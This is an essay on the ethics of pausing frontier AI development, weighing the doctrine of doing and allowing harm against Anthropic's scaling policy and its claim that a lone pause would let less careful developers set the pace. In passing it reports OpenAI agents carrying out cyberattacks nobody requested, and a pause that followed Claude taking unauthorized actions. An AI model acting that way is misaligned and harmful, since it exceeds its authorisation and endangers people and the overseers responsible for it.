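# Pausing frontier AI work as withdrawing a barrier against reckless developers

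## Doing harm, allowing harm and taking away a protection

Some companies do frontier work, meaning they train and release the most powerful AI systems in existence, while believing that such systems may one day cause a catastrophe. If such a company continues, one of its own systems may cause the catastrophe. If it stops and its rivals do not, the rivals will build the strongest systems, and companies usually justify continuing by saying that some of those rivals would be less careful. On that view, the company's presence at the frontier is a barrier against a harm that would otherwise occur, and a company that stops alone removes the barrier. Moral philosophers have long disagreed about whether removing a barrier is doing harm, allowing harm, or neither, and they have argued the point mostly with examples about safety nets and hospital machines.

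Fiona Woollard's survey *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* illustrates the difference between doing harm and allowing harm with a pair of cases. In the first, a mountain rescue worker is driving two badly injured men, Alistair and Bryan, to hospital and notices a third man, Charlie, trapped in the path of a boulder rolling downhill. Stopping to free Charlie would take so long that Alistair and Bryan would die. The worker drives on, and the boulder crushes Charlie. In the second, the boulder is stationary and blocks the only route that would reach the hospital in time. The worker can get through only by pushing it towards Charlie, who would otherwise survive.

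Either way one man dies and two live, yet it seems permissible to drive on and wrong to push the boulder. Pushing it is doing harm, which means bringing the harm about. Driving on is allowing harm, which means failing to prevent harm from another source.

### The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing

Philosophers who think this difference matters morally accept the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing, which holds that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing the same harm. The rescue cases show part of what this means, since saving two lives is reason enough to let Charlie die but not to kill him.

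The other part concerns what people must bear themselves. Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, observe that we do not normally think a person may break someone else's arm to keep his own from breaking. Letting the other person's arm break for the same reason seems more acceptable. Someone who broke an arm also owes the victim a good deal of compensation, while someone who merely let it break owes much less, perhaps nothing. Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, considers a case in which the person's own life is at stake. Bob has a fatal snakebite and must reach a hospital at once. Most people think he may refuse to park his car in front of a boulder that is about to kill a trapped man, because the delay would kill Bob. They do not think he may push a boulder onto the man to clear his own road, even though he will die if he doesn't.

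It is not obvious why the difference should matter, since in both kinds of case the victim would have escaped if the agent had behaved otherwise. Warren Quinn, one of the Doctrine's main defenders, argued that a person's body would not really be their own without it. If others could rightly destroy a man's body whenever they stood to gain more than he stood to lose, his own say would count for nothing and his body would in effect be common property. Woollard adds that giving up the Doctrine would have one of two unwelcome results. Either morality would let us kill to protect our personal projects, as it now lets us decline to save people for the sake of those projects, or it would demand constant sacrifice to save strangers. Consequentialists, who judge conduct by its results, are generally willing to accept some such result and reject the Doctrine.

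### Three distinctions that look similar

The distinction between doing and allowing harm does not seem to match the distinction between acting and not acting. In a case that Woollard takes from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, a man will become disfigured unless he has an expensive operation within a week. He grabs a rich stranger's wallet, which holds enough cash to pay for it. The stranger chases him and gets the wallet back, and the man becomes disfigured. The stranger acted, but the disfigurement came from a medical condition, so the stranger seems only to have allowed it. It also seems possible to do harm by not acting. Philippa Foot, whose 1967 article on abortion began the modern debate, remarked that an actor who fails to turn up for a performance generally spoils it, rather than allowing something else to spoil it. Some philosophers dispute examples of this kind because they analyse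 doing harm in terms of action.

Whether someone does or allows harm is a separate question from whether they intend it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives the example of a driver who hits and kills someone while trying to avoid killing a larger number. The driver kills the victim without intending the death. Conversely, a person who lets a child drown in order to inherit the child's fortune intends the death but only allows it. The difference between intended and merely foreseen harm belongs to the Doctrine of Double Effect. A company that halted frontier work would presumably not be aiming at a catastrophe, but that does not settle whether it would be doing harm.

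The most troublesome confusion is between doing harm and being to blame for it. A mother who does not feed her baby, so that it starves, behaves appallingly, and many people say that she killed it. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005), agree with McMahan that she let the baby die instead, and that we say "killed" because we condemn her so strongly. They point out that earthquakes kill, so killing cannot be a moral notion by definition. If "doing" meant the blameworthy kind of conduct, the Doctrine would also be true by definition and would tell us nothing.

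Blame is also at the centre of the best-known argument against the Doctrine. James Rachels (1975) imagined two men, each with a young cousin he wants dead. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones goes in to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and stands by. Rachels thought Jones no better than Smith and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Quinn replied that the Doctrine concerns what it takes to justify an act, not how bad the act is when nothing justifies it. The police, for example, need less reason than a neighbour does to enter your home without permission, but when they break in without good reason, it is at least as bad as when a neighbour does. Frances Kamm doubts that Smith and Jones are equals in the first place. She thinks that if killing either man would bring his cousin back to life, it would be permissible to kill Smith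 but not Jones. Quinn's reply seems to me more secure, since it does not depend on a judgment about so strange a possibility.

### Where removing a barrier fits

Someone who takes away a protection resembles the rescue worker who pushes the boulder in that they act, and the one who drives past in that they are not the source of the danger. This is usually called enabling harm. *The Moral Status of Enabling Harm* (Rickless 2011) defines it as withdrawing an obstacle that would, if left in place, prevent an existing causal sequence from leading to a foreseen harm.

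People who aren't philosophers have this difficulty too. Barry and colleagues gave 240 people in the United States one story each and asked whether it was a case of doing harm or allowing harm. In one story, John pushes a cart from the top of a hill, and it rolls down and injures Tom. In another, the cart is already rolling and John does not put a rock in its way. In a third, John removes a rock that would have stopped the cart. Each story had one version in which John knew that Tom would be hurt and could have avoided it without sacrificing anything, and another in which he did not know and could not have been expected to. The table gives the share of readers who chose "doing harm".

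| What John does | John knew | John could not have known |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes the cart | 83% | 57% |
| Does not stop the cart | 10% | 7% |
| Removes the rock | 63% | 20% |

The result for removing the rock is between the other two in both columns. Only thirty people read each version, so the individual percentages are rough, but the fall from 63% to 20% is too large to put down to chance. John's movements and Tom's injury are the same in both versions. Only John's guilt differs, and it greatly changes how people classify removing a barrier. Judgments about such cases are therefore weaker evidence than judgments about plain pushing or plain standing by, particularly when the person in the story is a villain.

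Removing a barrier can be as serious as launching a threat. Jonathan Schaffer pointed out in 2000 that in many guns the trigger works essentially by removing a barrier, and a person who shoots someone has plainly done harm. In response, some philosophers count every removal as doing harm, while others count every removal as allowing it. Others classify a removal by whose protection it was and whether the protection worked on its own, and still others treat enabling harm as a third category.

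### Four standard cases

Four stories recur in this literature, and any account has to explain the common judgments about them or explain them away. Those judgments are mostly philosophers' reports of how the stories strike them and their readers, and the experiments with the cart did not cover these stories. McMahan, who gave two of the four their present form, wrote *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993) partly to defend the moral relevance of the distinction between killing and letting die, but he suggested there that the intuitions behind it may be less well grounded than one would like.

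The first case is Impoverished Village. A man has given his accountant full power of attorney. He learns that, because of a misunderstanding, the accountant is about to sign away a tenth of his income to save the lives of people in a remote and very poor village. He phones the accountant to stop the donation, and the villagers go without the money that would have saved them. McMahan adapted the story from an example that Jonathan Bennett published in 1981, in which a benefactor rings her attorney to cancel a payment that would have kept a starving child alive. The man's call seems a clear case of allowing harm. People may think badly of him, but in roughly the way they would think badly of someone who never gave, and it does not seem to matter that he had to act to stop the donation.

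In Hospital, a case Rickless discusses, the protection is already working. A doctor has just connected a patient to a respirator, and the patient will die if anyone moves or unplugs him. Five more patients then arrive who will die without the respirator, and the doctor unplugs the first patient to save them. Most people again think the doctor allows the first patient to die, even though the doctor personally ends the treatment and the patient would otherwise have lived. Persson and Savulescu would disagree, because they think anyone who withdraws life support that is keeping a patient alive causes the death. They suspect that McMahan calls such withdrawals letting die because he already thinks them permissible. They agree that many of these withdrawals are permissible, but object to calling them letting die.

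In the case called Burning Building, a person trapped at the top of a tall burning building jumps. A firefighter quickly sets up a self-standing net and leaves to do other work. An enemy of the jumper then takes the net away, and the jumper hits the ground and dies. The enemy only removed a net, and did not start the fire or make anyone jump. Even so, the common judgment is that he did harm, and most people would say without hesitation that he killed the jumper.

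The enemy's malice may account for some of that, as John's guilty knowledge did in the story of the rock. McMahan compared the enemy with the firefighter, who in another version takes the same net away to catch two other people, and judged that the firefighter only allows the first jumper to die. But the enemy and the firefighter differ in motive as well as in their connection to the net, so the comparison alone does not show which difference explains the contrasting judgments.

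The last case, Gallows, comes from work by Kadri Vihvelin and Terrance Tomkow. An innocent man stands on a trap door with a noose around his neck. Someone pulls a lever that opens the trap door, and the man falls and the rope kills him. This too seems a clear case of doing harm, and here the judgment does not appear to depend on malice. We would say that a conscientious official who pulled the lever had killed the man, even though the lever only removed the floor that was keeping him from falling.

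## The claim that stopping alone would let less careful developers lead

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude AI models, includes this claim in the safety policy that sets its conditions for building and releasing new systems. The wording dates from *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February. The company wrote that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others kept training and releasing systems without strong protections, the world could become less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Responsible developers would also lose their ability to do safety research and benefit the public.

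### From a promise to pause to a comparison with rivals

Anthropic had begun with a different rule. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the company's first policy, published in September 2023, as a public commitment not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe until it had safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. The commitment took the form of if-then rules. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company had to stop until it had stricter safeguards, whatever other companies were doing. But Anthropic could revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones.

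Version 3.0 replaced the rule, which left Anthropic open to the charge of breaking a promise. Anthropic reasoned that the danger depends on what all developers do, so the risk to watch is the whole industry's rather than that of one company's models. The company now lists the measures it plans to take regardless of its competitors separately from more ambitious ones that it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone.

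In a post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also argued that one company might be unable to build the safeguards that later models would need. It cited a report from the research institute RAND on protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model. RAND judged the highest standard of protection "currently not possible" and thought that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. A company that had promised to reach such a standard before continuing might have had to stop indefinitely. But this difficulty does not show that stopping would make anyone less safe, so Anthropic still needs the claim that less careful developers would take the lead.

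Anthropic made that claim as a forecast, writing that the situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. It revised the policy four more times over the next five months, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still contained the same words.

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. They thought that an effective slowdown would probably be good, but that one that merely let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. A meaningful pause would require several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. That is hard to arrange, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile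 silos and whoever continued in secret could take the lead. Favaro and Clark expected that Anthropic would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. They wrote that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less", since it would change who was in front without creating the wider public deliberation they thought was missing.

The remark that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish little is weaker than the policy's claim that it would make the world less safe. If only the weaker claim is true, a company that pauses alone makes a sacrifice for little gain, but nobody loses any protection. Frontier work is a barrier against reckless developers only if the stronger claim is true. The two claims are easy to confuse because both count against stopping alone.

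Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, returned to the subject in two essays that autumn. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies had to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, chiefly because AI was helping to build its own successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He proposed "pacing", which he distinguished from halting training. Anthropic would first give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, whether or not anyone followed. The other steps, limits on the rate of progress within democratic countries and an agreement with authoritarian governments, required coordination.

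In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. Only the first reason is about what others would do if Anthropic stopped, and it differs slightly from the concern in the policy. Developers with weak protections are dangerous because they are careless, whereas an authoritarian state might be dangerous even if its engineers were very careful.

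Amodei added in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He apparently meant the belief that AI can be built safely. If so, he seems to accept a limit on the argument about rivals, which is that at some level of danger his company should stop whatever they do. If all that mattered were keeping less careful companies from leading, a discovery that nobody could build AI safely would be no reason to stop alone, because the rivals would carry on and the careful company's systems might still be a little less dangerous than theirs.

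### Three ways frontier work could protect people

Anthropic's documents describe at least three ways a cautious developer's frontier work might hold back harm, and a pause would affect each differently.

The simplest argument is that whoever has the most capable system decides how thoroughly to test it and what protections to release it with. A careful company that reaches a dangerous capability first can slow down at that point while others catch up. Amodei also expects well-built systems to be among the best defences against AI that is carelessly built or maliciously used. But a lead protects people only for a time, because the companies behind can still reach the same capability later. The leads are also short. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quoted a passage of the November essay in which Amodei estimated that a few months at most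 usually separate the American companies, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months.

Frontier work may also give a company the means to do safety research, probably because researchers need strong models to study and selling those models pays for the research. Amodei's September essay supports the first point. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because trying to solve the problem with the models of the time was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". However, he was arguing for going more slowly, and he thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. A company that stopped training new models could presumably keep studying the ones it had. Its research would suffer once those models had fallen well behind or the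 money ran short, so this is a stronger reason against a long pause than against a brief one.

Amodei puts most weight on influence, which he calls the "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety techniques that other companies can adopt, and it shares its analyses of risk so that the public can oversee the industry better. Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited came because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. He says those companies then take more interest in it almost without fail, and that something similar sometimes happens with customers and the media. Anthropic also credits its first policy with helping to shape early rules in California, New York and the European Union. So far, the evidence on how far any of this holds rivals back is mostly the company's own account.

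In November Amodei denied that the Race to the Top was a matter of "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He described it as setting an example of responsible practice and letting market pressure spread it. His argument therefore depends less on being ahead than one would expect from the policy's sentence about who would set the pace. He did say that Anthropic has more influence when it leads, though he admitted that leading also speeds up the whole field, and he added in a note that the approach still works to some extent from behind. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, and he objected that the company is racing towards superintelligence to raise standards it could also raise from second place.

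Amodei's note does not cover leaving the frontier altogether, which is a bigger step than losing first place. People who want to work on the strongest models would presumably go elsewhere, as would customers who want to use them. Anyone could still use the techniques the company had already published. A pause might also set an example of its own.

Influence can also lower standards. The research organisation GovAI concluded in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that it was better, on balance, for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow. But GovAI worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

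### When Anthropic thinks a pause would help

Appendix A of Anthropic's policy is the clearest evidence of how the company applies the claim. It sets out what Anthropic will do depending on where its competitors stand. The appendix's promises to delay apply to models that the company classes as "highly capable", meaning they cross its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic reaches that threshold if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, with automated research as a plausible cause of much of the increase.

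Suppose first that Anthropic has built a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. It then requires itself to make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and it will delay development and release until it can. This commitment ends if Anthropic comes to believe that it no longer has a significant lead.

Anthropic promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay until it can, if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has highly capable models, or soon will, can make a convincing case for safety. A pause in that situation would leave the frontier to companies that were already controlling the risk. The promise does not apply if even one of these competitors is careless or has safety measures that Anthropic cannot assess. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to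 tell which situation it is in.

Anthropic also promises that if a competitor adopts a much better safety measure that the company could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, though it will not necessarily delay anything.

In Appendix A, Anthropic promises to delay when no competitor is close enough to take the lead, or when those that are close are careful. It makes no such promise when competitors are close and at least one may be careless, which is when stopping could hand the lead to a less careful developer. For cases the appendix does not cover, Anthropic commits only to "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. It added that assurance to the policy in April 2026 and described the revision as mostly a clarification.

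The policy requires Anthropic to explain itself if it judges the risk from the industry's systems to be high and justifies continuing partly by arguing that its own systems add relatively little to that risk. It must describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', what part the comparison played in the decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

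By November 2026 some of this was no longer hypothetical. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two documents that Anthropic issued a day apart. On 9 November Anthropic assessed its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as falling short of the threshold for automated research, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November it stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. METR, an independent organisation with access to Anthropic's internal data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

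Anthropic would count as being in the lead, by its own definition, if it will soon have a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The filing makes the first condition more likely to be met, but the second is hard to reconcile with Amodei's remark that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic nevertheless paused part of its work. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei announced on 30 November that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it had also paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said the delay was meant to meet a higher standard and was not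 a response to any incident. In the passage that StanislavKrym quoted, he mentioned competitors only to show how much the company would give up by waiting six weeks.

This looks like the kind of pause that Anthropic had said it would consider but did not promise. It suggests that the company's objection to stopping alone depends on how long the stop lasts. A six-week pause would use up part of a lead of a few months. By Amodei's estimates, a year-long pause would probably put the company behind its American competitors, and perhaps some Chinese ones.

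### What other developers say about rivals

Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 credits its first policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months. Both companies' frameworks have since taken rivals' conduct into account. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its required safeguards in an area of risk if another developer released a dangerously capable system without comparable protections. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change, and judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and its safeguards would have to remain stronger than the other developer's. The 2025 editions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describe some measures as recommendations for the industry as a whole, since they would protect society only if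 all the relevant developers offered similar protection.

Both clauses rest on the idea that one company's caution achieves less when others are careless. *When AI builds itself* makes a similar remark about how little one laboratory can accomplish. This idea is not the same as the claim that the company's own presence at the frontier keeps people safe.

OpenAI has also paused work while its competitors continued. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it halted some model work in August after finding that its forthcoming model Astra posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down. By September, both companies had paused some training and releases, but neither had stopped entirely, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took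 unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI had addressed who should set the pace in June, saying that democratic governments must ultimately make the rules, "not private companies acting alone" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better for itself by pressing on, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both held back. This gives a company a self-interested reason to continue, since stopping would lose it customers and revenue. The claim about less careful rivals is that stopping would be worse for everyone else. A company can believe both, and it is hard to tell from outside which one motivates it.

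### An argument from outcomes

Anthropic and Amodei defend the claim by comparing outcomes. In its policy, Anthropic considers whether a pause would result in "a world that is less safe", and Amodei wrote that a company run as he intended could make AI less dangerous overall than "it would be if we didn't exist". Their argument relies only on the prediction that more harm would follow, and neither uses the distinction between doing and allowing harm or argues that a company would harm people by pausing.

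For a consequentialist, the prediction that less careful developers would lead is most of what matters. Someone who accepts the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing needs to know more, because the outcome is the same whether the rescue worker drives past Charlie or pushes the boulder onto him. Amodei's comparison with a world in which Anthropic never existed also leaves out a difference that matters in the case of the burning building. The jumper dies whether nobody put up a net or somebody took it away, but we ask whether someone killed him only if somebody took it away.

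## Accounts that treat every removed protection alike

If a cautious developer's frontier work holds less careful rivals back, then stopping removes a barrier. The simplest way to judge the company is to treat every removal of a barrier as the same kind of conduct. Some philosophers hold that removing a barrier is always doing harm, and others that it is always allowing harm. They wrote about rocks, nets and respirators, so what their accounts imply for an AI pause is an inference they did not draw themselves. In the pause considered here, the company stops training stronger models and does nothing else.

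### Removing a barrier as doing harm

Under Warren Quinn's test, a person does harm if their most direct contribution to it is an action, and allows harm if that contribution is an inaction. A contribution is indirect when it explains the harm only by explaining another contribution. The rescue worker who drives past Charlie acts, but his driving explains Charlie's death only because it explains why he did not stop and free him. His more direct contribution is not freeing Charlie, which is an inaction.

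When someone removes a barrier, usually nothing they fail to do explains the resulting harm more directly than the removal. This is true of the enemy who takes away the net in the burning building case, and of a person who unplugs a respirator. Woollard therefore concludes, in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, that Quinn seems forced to count every active removal as doing harm. Quinn thought his account might need "special amendments" for some withdrawals of help, but never explained them.

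By Quinn's test, a company that pauses allows harm, although one might expect the pause to count as doing harm too. Suppose a company stops training stronger models, a less careful rival takes the lead, and the rival's system causes a catastrophe. The company's directors met, voted and told the staff to stop. These were actions, but like the rescue worker's driving, they contributed to the catastrophe only because they led the company not to train the models that would have held the rival back. The company's most direct contribution is that it did not train those models, which is an inaction.

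This reasoning treats the company as a single agent that both makes the decisions and does the work. But a chief executive who orders engineers to stop has, as an individual, acted to change what other people do. The man in Impoverished Village does the same when he phones his accountant. Unless the accountant's nonpayment counts as the man's own inaction, Quinn would have to say that the man harms the villagers, which almost nobody believes. So Quinn needs either his missing amendments or a rule for when one person's inaction counts as another's.

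Quinn made one exception, for inaction that counts as doing harm. In his example, you are on a train, going to save some people from drowning, when you notice a person tied to the tracks ahead. You could stop the train, but you let it run because you want it to take you to the drowning people. Quinn thought that you kill the person on the tracks, because the train crushes him while moving as you want it to. If you had some other reason for not stopping it, and would not have minded if somebody else had, you would only let him die. A cautious developer would not normally fall under this exception, because it does not want its rivals to continue and would presumably be glad if someone stopped them. A company that stopped frontier work while holding a large stake in a rival would be harder to classify.

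Jonathan Bennett objected that Quinn assumed we already know which ways of behaving are actions. Quinn's account does not explain why failing to help is not an action, or why pushing the boulder is not a failure to leave it where it was. Bennett wanted a test that did not depend on the words we happen to use.

Bennett set out this account in *Morality and Consequences* (1980), using three cases that resemble the ones about John and the cart. A vehicle is on a slope above a cliff, and John pushes it over the edge, kicks away a rock that would have stopped it, or fails to put a rock in its way. Bennett considers all the ways John could have moved at the time. In the second case, only a tiny share of them would have dislodged the rock, and the vehicle would have been safe if he had stood still, sat down or walked off, so the kick counts as doing harm, like the push. In the third case, the vehicle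 is already rolling with no rock in its path, and nearly anything John could do would end with it going over the cliff. On this view, a person does harm by behaving in one of the few ways that lead to it, and allows harm when most of the ways they could have behaved would have led to it.

Because there are infinitely many possible movements on either side, Bennett compared them by how specific they are instead of counting them. Two descriptions of a movement cover equally large ranges of possibilities if they are equally precise about its direction and speed. For every kick that would dislodge the rock, there is an equally specific near miss, such as the same kick aimed slightly to one side. The near misses therefore cover as large a range as the successful kicks, even without the movements that are nothing like a kick.

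Bennett admitted that most people would say John "lets" the vehicle go when he kicks the rock away. He took this as evidence that "let" is a poor word for the purpose. In *Negation and Abstention* he still thought it obvious that John makes the vehicle fall.

We can ask the same question about a company. Of the many ways it could use its staff, computers and money over the next year, only a few would hold its rivals back. It could, for example, train models at the frontier, protect them well and persuade others to copy the protections. If it instead sold its existing models, turned to medical software, gave its money away or closed down, the rivals would take the lead. So by Bennett's test a company that stops training stronger models allows harm, even though John does harm when he kicks away the rock. The rock stays where it is unless John does one of a few things to it, whereas the company's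 influence on its rivals lasts only while it does one of the few things that maintain it.

However, Bennett's measure applies to bodies, which companies don't have. He said that it would not work for colours, because there is no objective way to decide whether "shocking pink" and "royal blue" are equally specific. There is also no agreed way to decide how wide a range of possibilities "sells its existing models" covers compared with "trains a stronger one". In *Positive/Negative* (1995), a chapter of his book *The Act Itself*, Bennett considered measuring possibilities by something other than ways of moving. In the plain case the imbalance is probably large enough that a rough measure will do, but in closer cases the verdict could depend on which measure is used.

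Another difficulty is that a pause would change only the odds of a catastrophe. Bennett assumed for simplicity that the vehicle is certainly safe if John does one thing and certainly doomed if he does another. In another of his examples, a person opens the gate at a railway crossing and so raises someone's chance of being hit by a train from nothing to 10%. If a train hits the victim, Bennett thought, the person who opened the gate contributed to the death by doing something but did not kill anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case that points the other way, in which a poisoner may count as killing her victim even if there was a 20% chance that the poison would not work. Perhaps the size of the risk explains the difference. If so, "killing" would be the wrong word for a pause that made a catastrophe slightly more likely, even for someone who thought that pausing counted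 as doing harm.

### Does it matter which side of Bennett's line a pause falls on?

The usual objection to Bennett's test concerns people who keep still. Henry is in a sealed room full of fine metal dust. If he does not move, the dust will settle and close an electric circuit, setting off an explosion that will kill Bill. Any movement would prevent this. Because keeping still is only one of the countless things Henry could do, Bennett's test implies that he does harm by it. Quinn thought Henry would merely allow Bill to die, and could permissibly keep still if that were necessary to save five other people.

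Bennett stood by his test and gave the example of someone who sits on another person's chest and suffocates her by staying there. This does seem to be a case of doing harm. So a company cannot show that it only allowed harm just by pointing out that it did nothing, because doing nothing can be the unusual course.

Bennett did not think that any of this made a moral difference. It seemed obvious to him that people are no less to blame for a disaster merely because most of their alternatives would also have led to it. In *Positive and Negative Relevance* (1983), he traced the common opinion that the distinction matters to facts that tend to accompany it. It is usually easy to avoid bringing about a harm, because almost anything else will do, whereas preventing one may be difficult or expensive. People who bring about a harm are also more likely to know that they are causing it.

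Bennett's explanation has an awkward consequence for a company that stops frontier work. The usual excuse for allowing harm is that preventing it would have been too great a burden. A company that stops cannot plausibly say this, because frontier work brings in customers and revenue, and continuing would often have been more profitable. Its excuse would have to be that continuing was itself dangerous to others. That may be a better excuse, but it does not depend on the distinction between doing and allowing harm.

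### Removing a barrier as allowing harm

Philippa Foot approached the question through what she called the sequence that leads to a harm. In *Killing and Letting Die*, she observed that a coroner's verdict on what someone died of assumes that we can usually pick out the fatal sequence, such as a poisoning or a disease. We can then ask how a person was related to it. Foot distinguished four relations:

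- **Initiating** a sequence is starting it, as someone does who puts poison in a drink.
- **Sustaining** it is keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped.
- **Enabling** it is removing something that would have brought it to a halt.
- **Forbearing to prevent** it is not taking a step that would have stopped it.

Foot holds that people do harm when they start or sustain a harmful sequence of events, and allow harm when they enable such a sequence or refrain from preventing it. On this account, a doctor who unplugs a respirator allows the patient to die of the condition that made it necessary.

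Foot granted that turning off a respirator might be called killing, but thought it morally indistinguishable from allowing someone to die. She added that the moral problems would be the same if the machine had to be turned on each morning. Of these cases, this one is closest to a pause, because a company that stays at the frontier has to decide repeatedly to train another model. Foot's remark implies that it would make no moral difference whether the company cancelled its next model or never began it. The harmful sequence is the rivals' careless work, which the company did not start and is not keeping going, so a company that paused would be allowing harm. This would be less clear if the rivals were hurrying mainly to keep up with the company, because it might then be partly sustaining the race.

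Quinn objected with another case. A man regularly stokes his aged neighbour's furnace before it runs out of fuel. One day he rushes off to save some friends instead, and the neighbour dies of cold. The man clearly lets the neighbour die, but it seems odd to say that the neighbour was already in danger before he left. Similarly, when a company pauses, its rivals may not yet have begun to build the system that will do the damage.

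Woollard answers that the order of events does not matter. A driver who leaves a man trapped on a hillside allows his death even if the boulder that kills him starts to roll several hours later. What matters is whether the sequence is independent of the person's behaviour in the right way. But a harm that someone allows always depends on their behaviour to some extent, because they could have prevented it, and Foot did not explain what kind of independence she meant. In *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences*, Woollard proposed that people bring about an outcome only if their behaviour is part of the sequence that leads to it. She thought this version withstood Quinn's and Bennett's objections but was incomplete, because it still needs an account of what makes something part of a sequence rather than just a condition for it.

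A company that only allowed harm could still be to blame. Foot explained the difference between doing harm and allowing it through two kinds of duty, the duty not to interfere with people and the duty to provide them with goods or services. Interfering generally takes more to justify than failing to help. But the duty to help can be strict, as it is when a child is drowning in a bath, and Foot saw no reason to think that leaving the child there is less bad than pushing it under. A company that had allowed a catastrophe would still have to explain why it did not prevent it. On Foot's view, it could give reasons, such as the danger from its own systems, that would not justify starting the events that led to the catastrophe.

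### Rickless on the enemy and the gallows

Rickless defends the view that enabling harm is morally equivalent to allowing it. Two of the standard cases are difficult for him because they look like plain killing. In one, an enemy takes away the net, and in the other, a lever opens the trap door under a man with a noose around his neck. He gives a different explanation for each.

Rickless thinks the enemy's malice distorts our judgment. He says that if a passer-by moved the net from under one person to save five others, we would judge that the passer-by only allowed the one to die. The cart experiment gives him some support, since far fewer readers said that John did harm by removing the rock when he could not have known that Tom would be hurt.

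But the experiment also counts against Rickless. If guilt distorted judgment in general, John's guilty knowledge should also have led many more readers to say that he did harm when he merely failed to stop the cart. It hardly changed their answers there, so they must have seen some difference between removing a barrier and not providing one. Rickless could reply that blame has the most effect on cases that are already unclear, and the experiment does not rule that out.

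Woollard constructed a pair of cases in which a private citizen needs a net to save his wife, Violet, who is trapped in another burning building. In the first, he moves his own net, which was about to catch the jumper. In the second, he takes a net that belongs to the jumper. Woollard judges that he allows harm in the first case and does harm in the second, although he has the same admirable reason in both. If she is right, malice is not the whole explanation. Rickless might say that in the second case the husband commits a theft as well as allowing a death, and that we object to the theft. But someone who died because a stranger took their net would have a far more serious complaint than the loss of the net.

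Woollard also reports a judgment that is awkward for her own side. If a man moves his own net merely because the heat might damage its expensive frame, many people would call it murder, but they would not if he had refused to bring the net. This suggests that actively taking help away troubles us for some reason other than malice or who owns the help. Woollard explains this by saying that the distinction between action and inaction matters morally, separately from the distinction between doing and allowing harm. A company that stopped to save money might well be judged more harshly than one that stopped for safety, even if both only allowed harm.

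Rickless agrees that the person who pulls the lever on a gallows does harm, but he denies that this is a case of enabling. In his view, nothing was threatening the man until the trap door opened, so pulling the lever starts a new sequence instead of removing an obstacle to an old one. This is plausible, and it would also explain why someone who fires a gun does harm even if the trigger works by releasing a spring.

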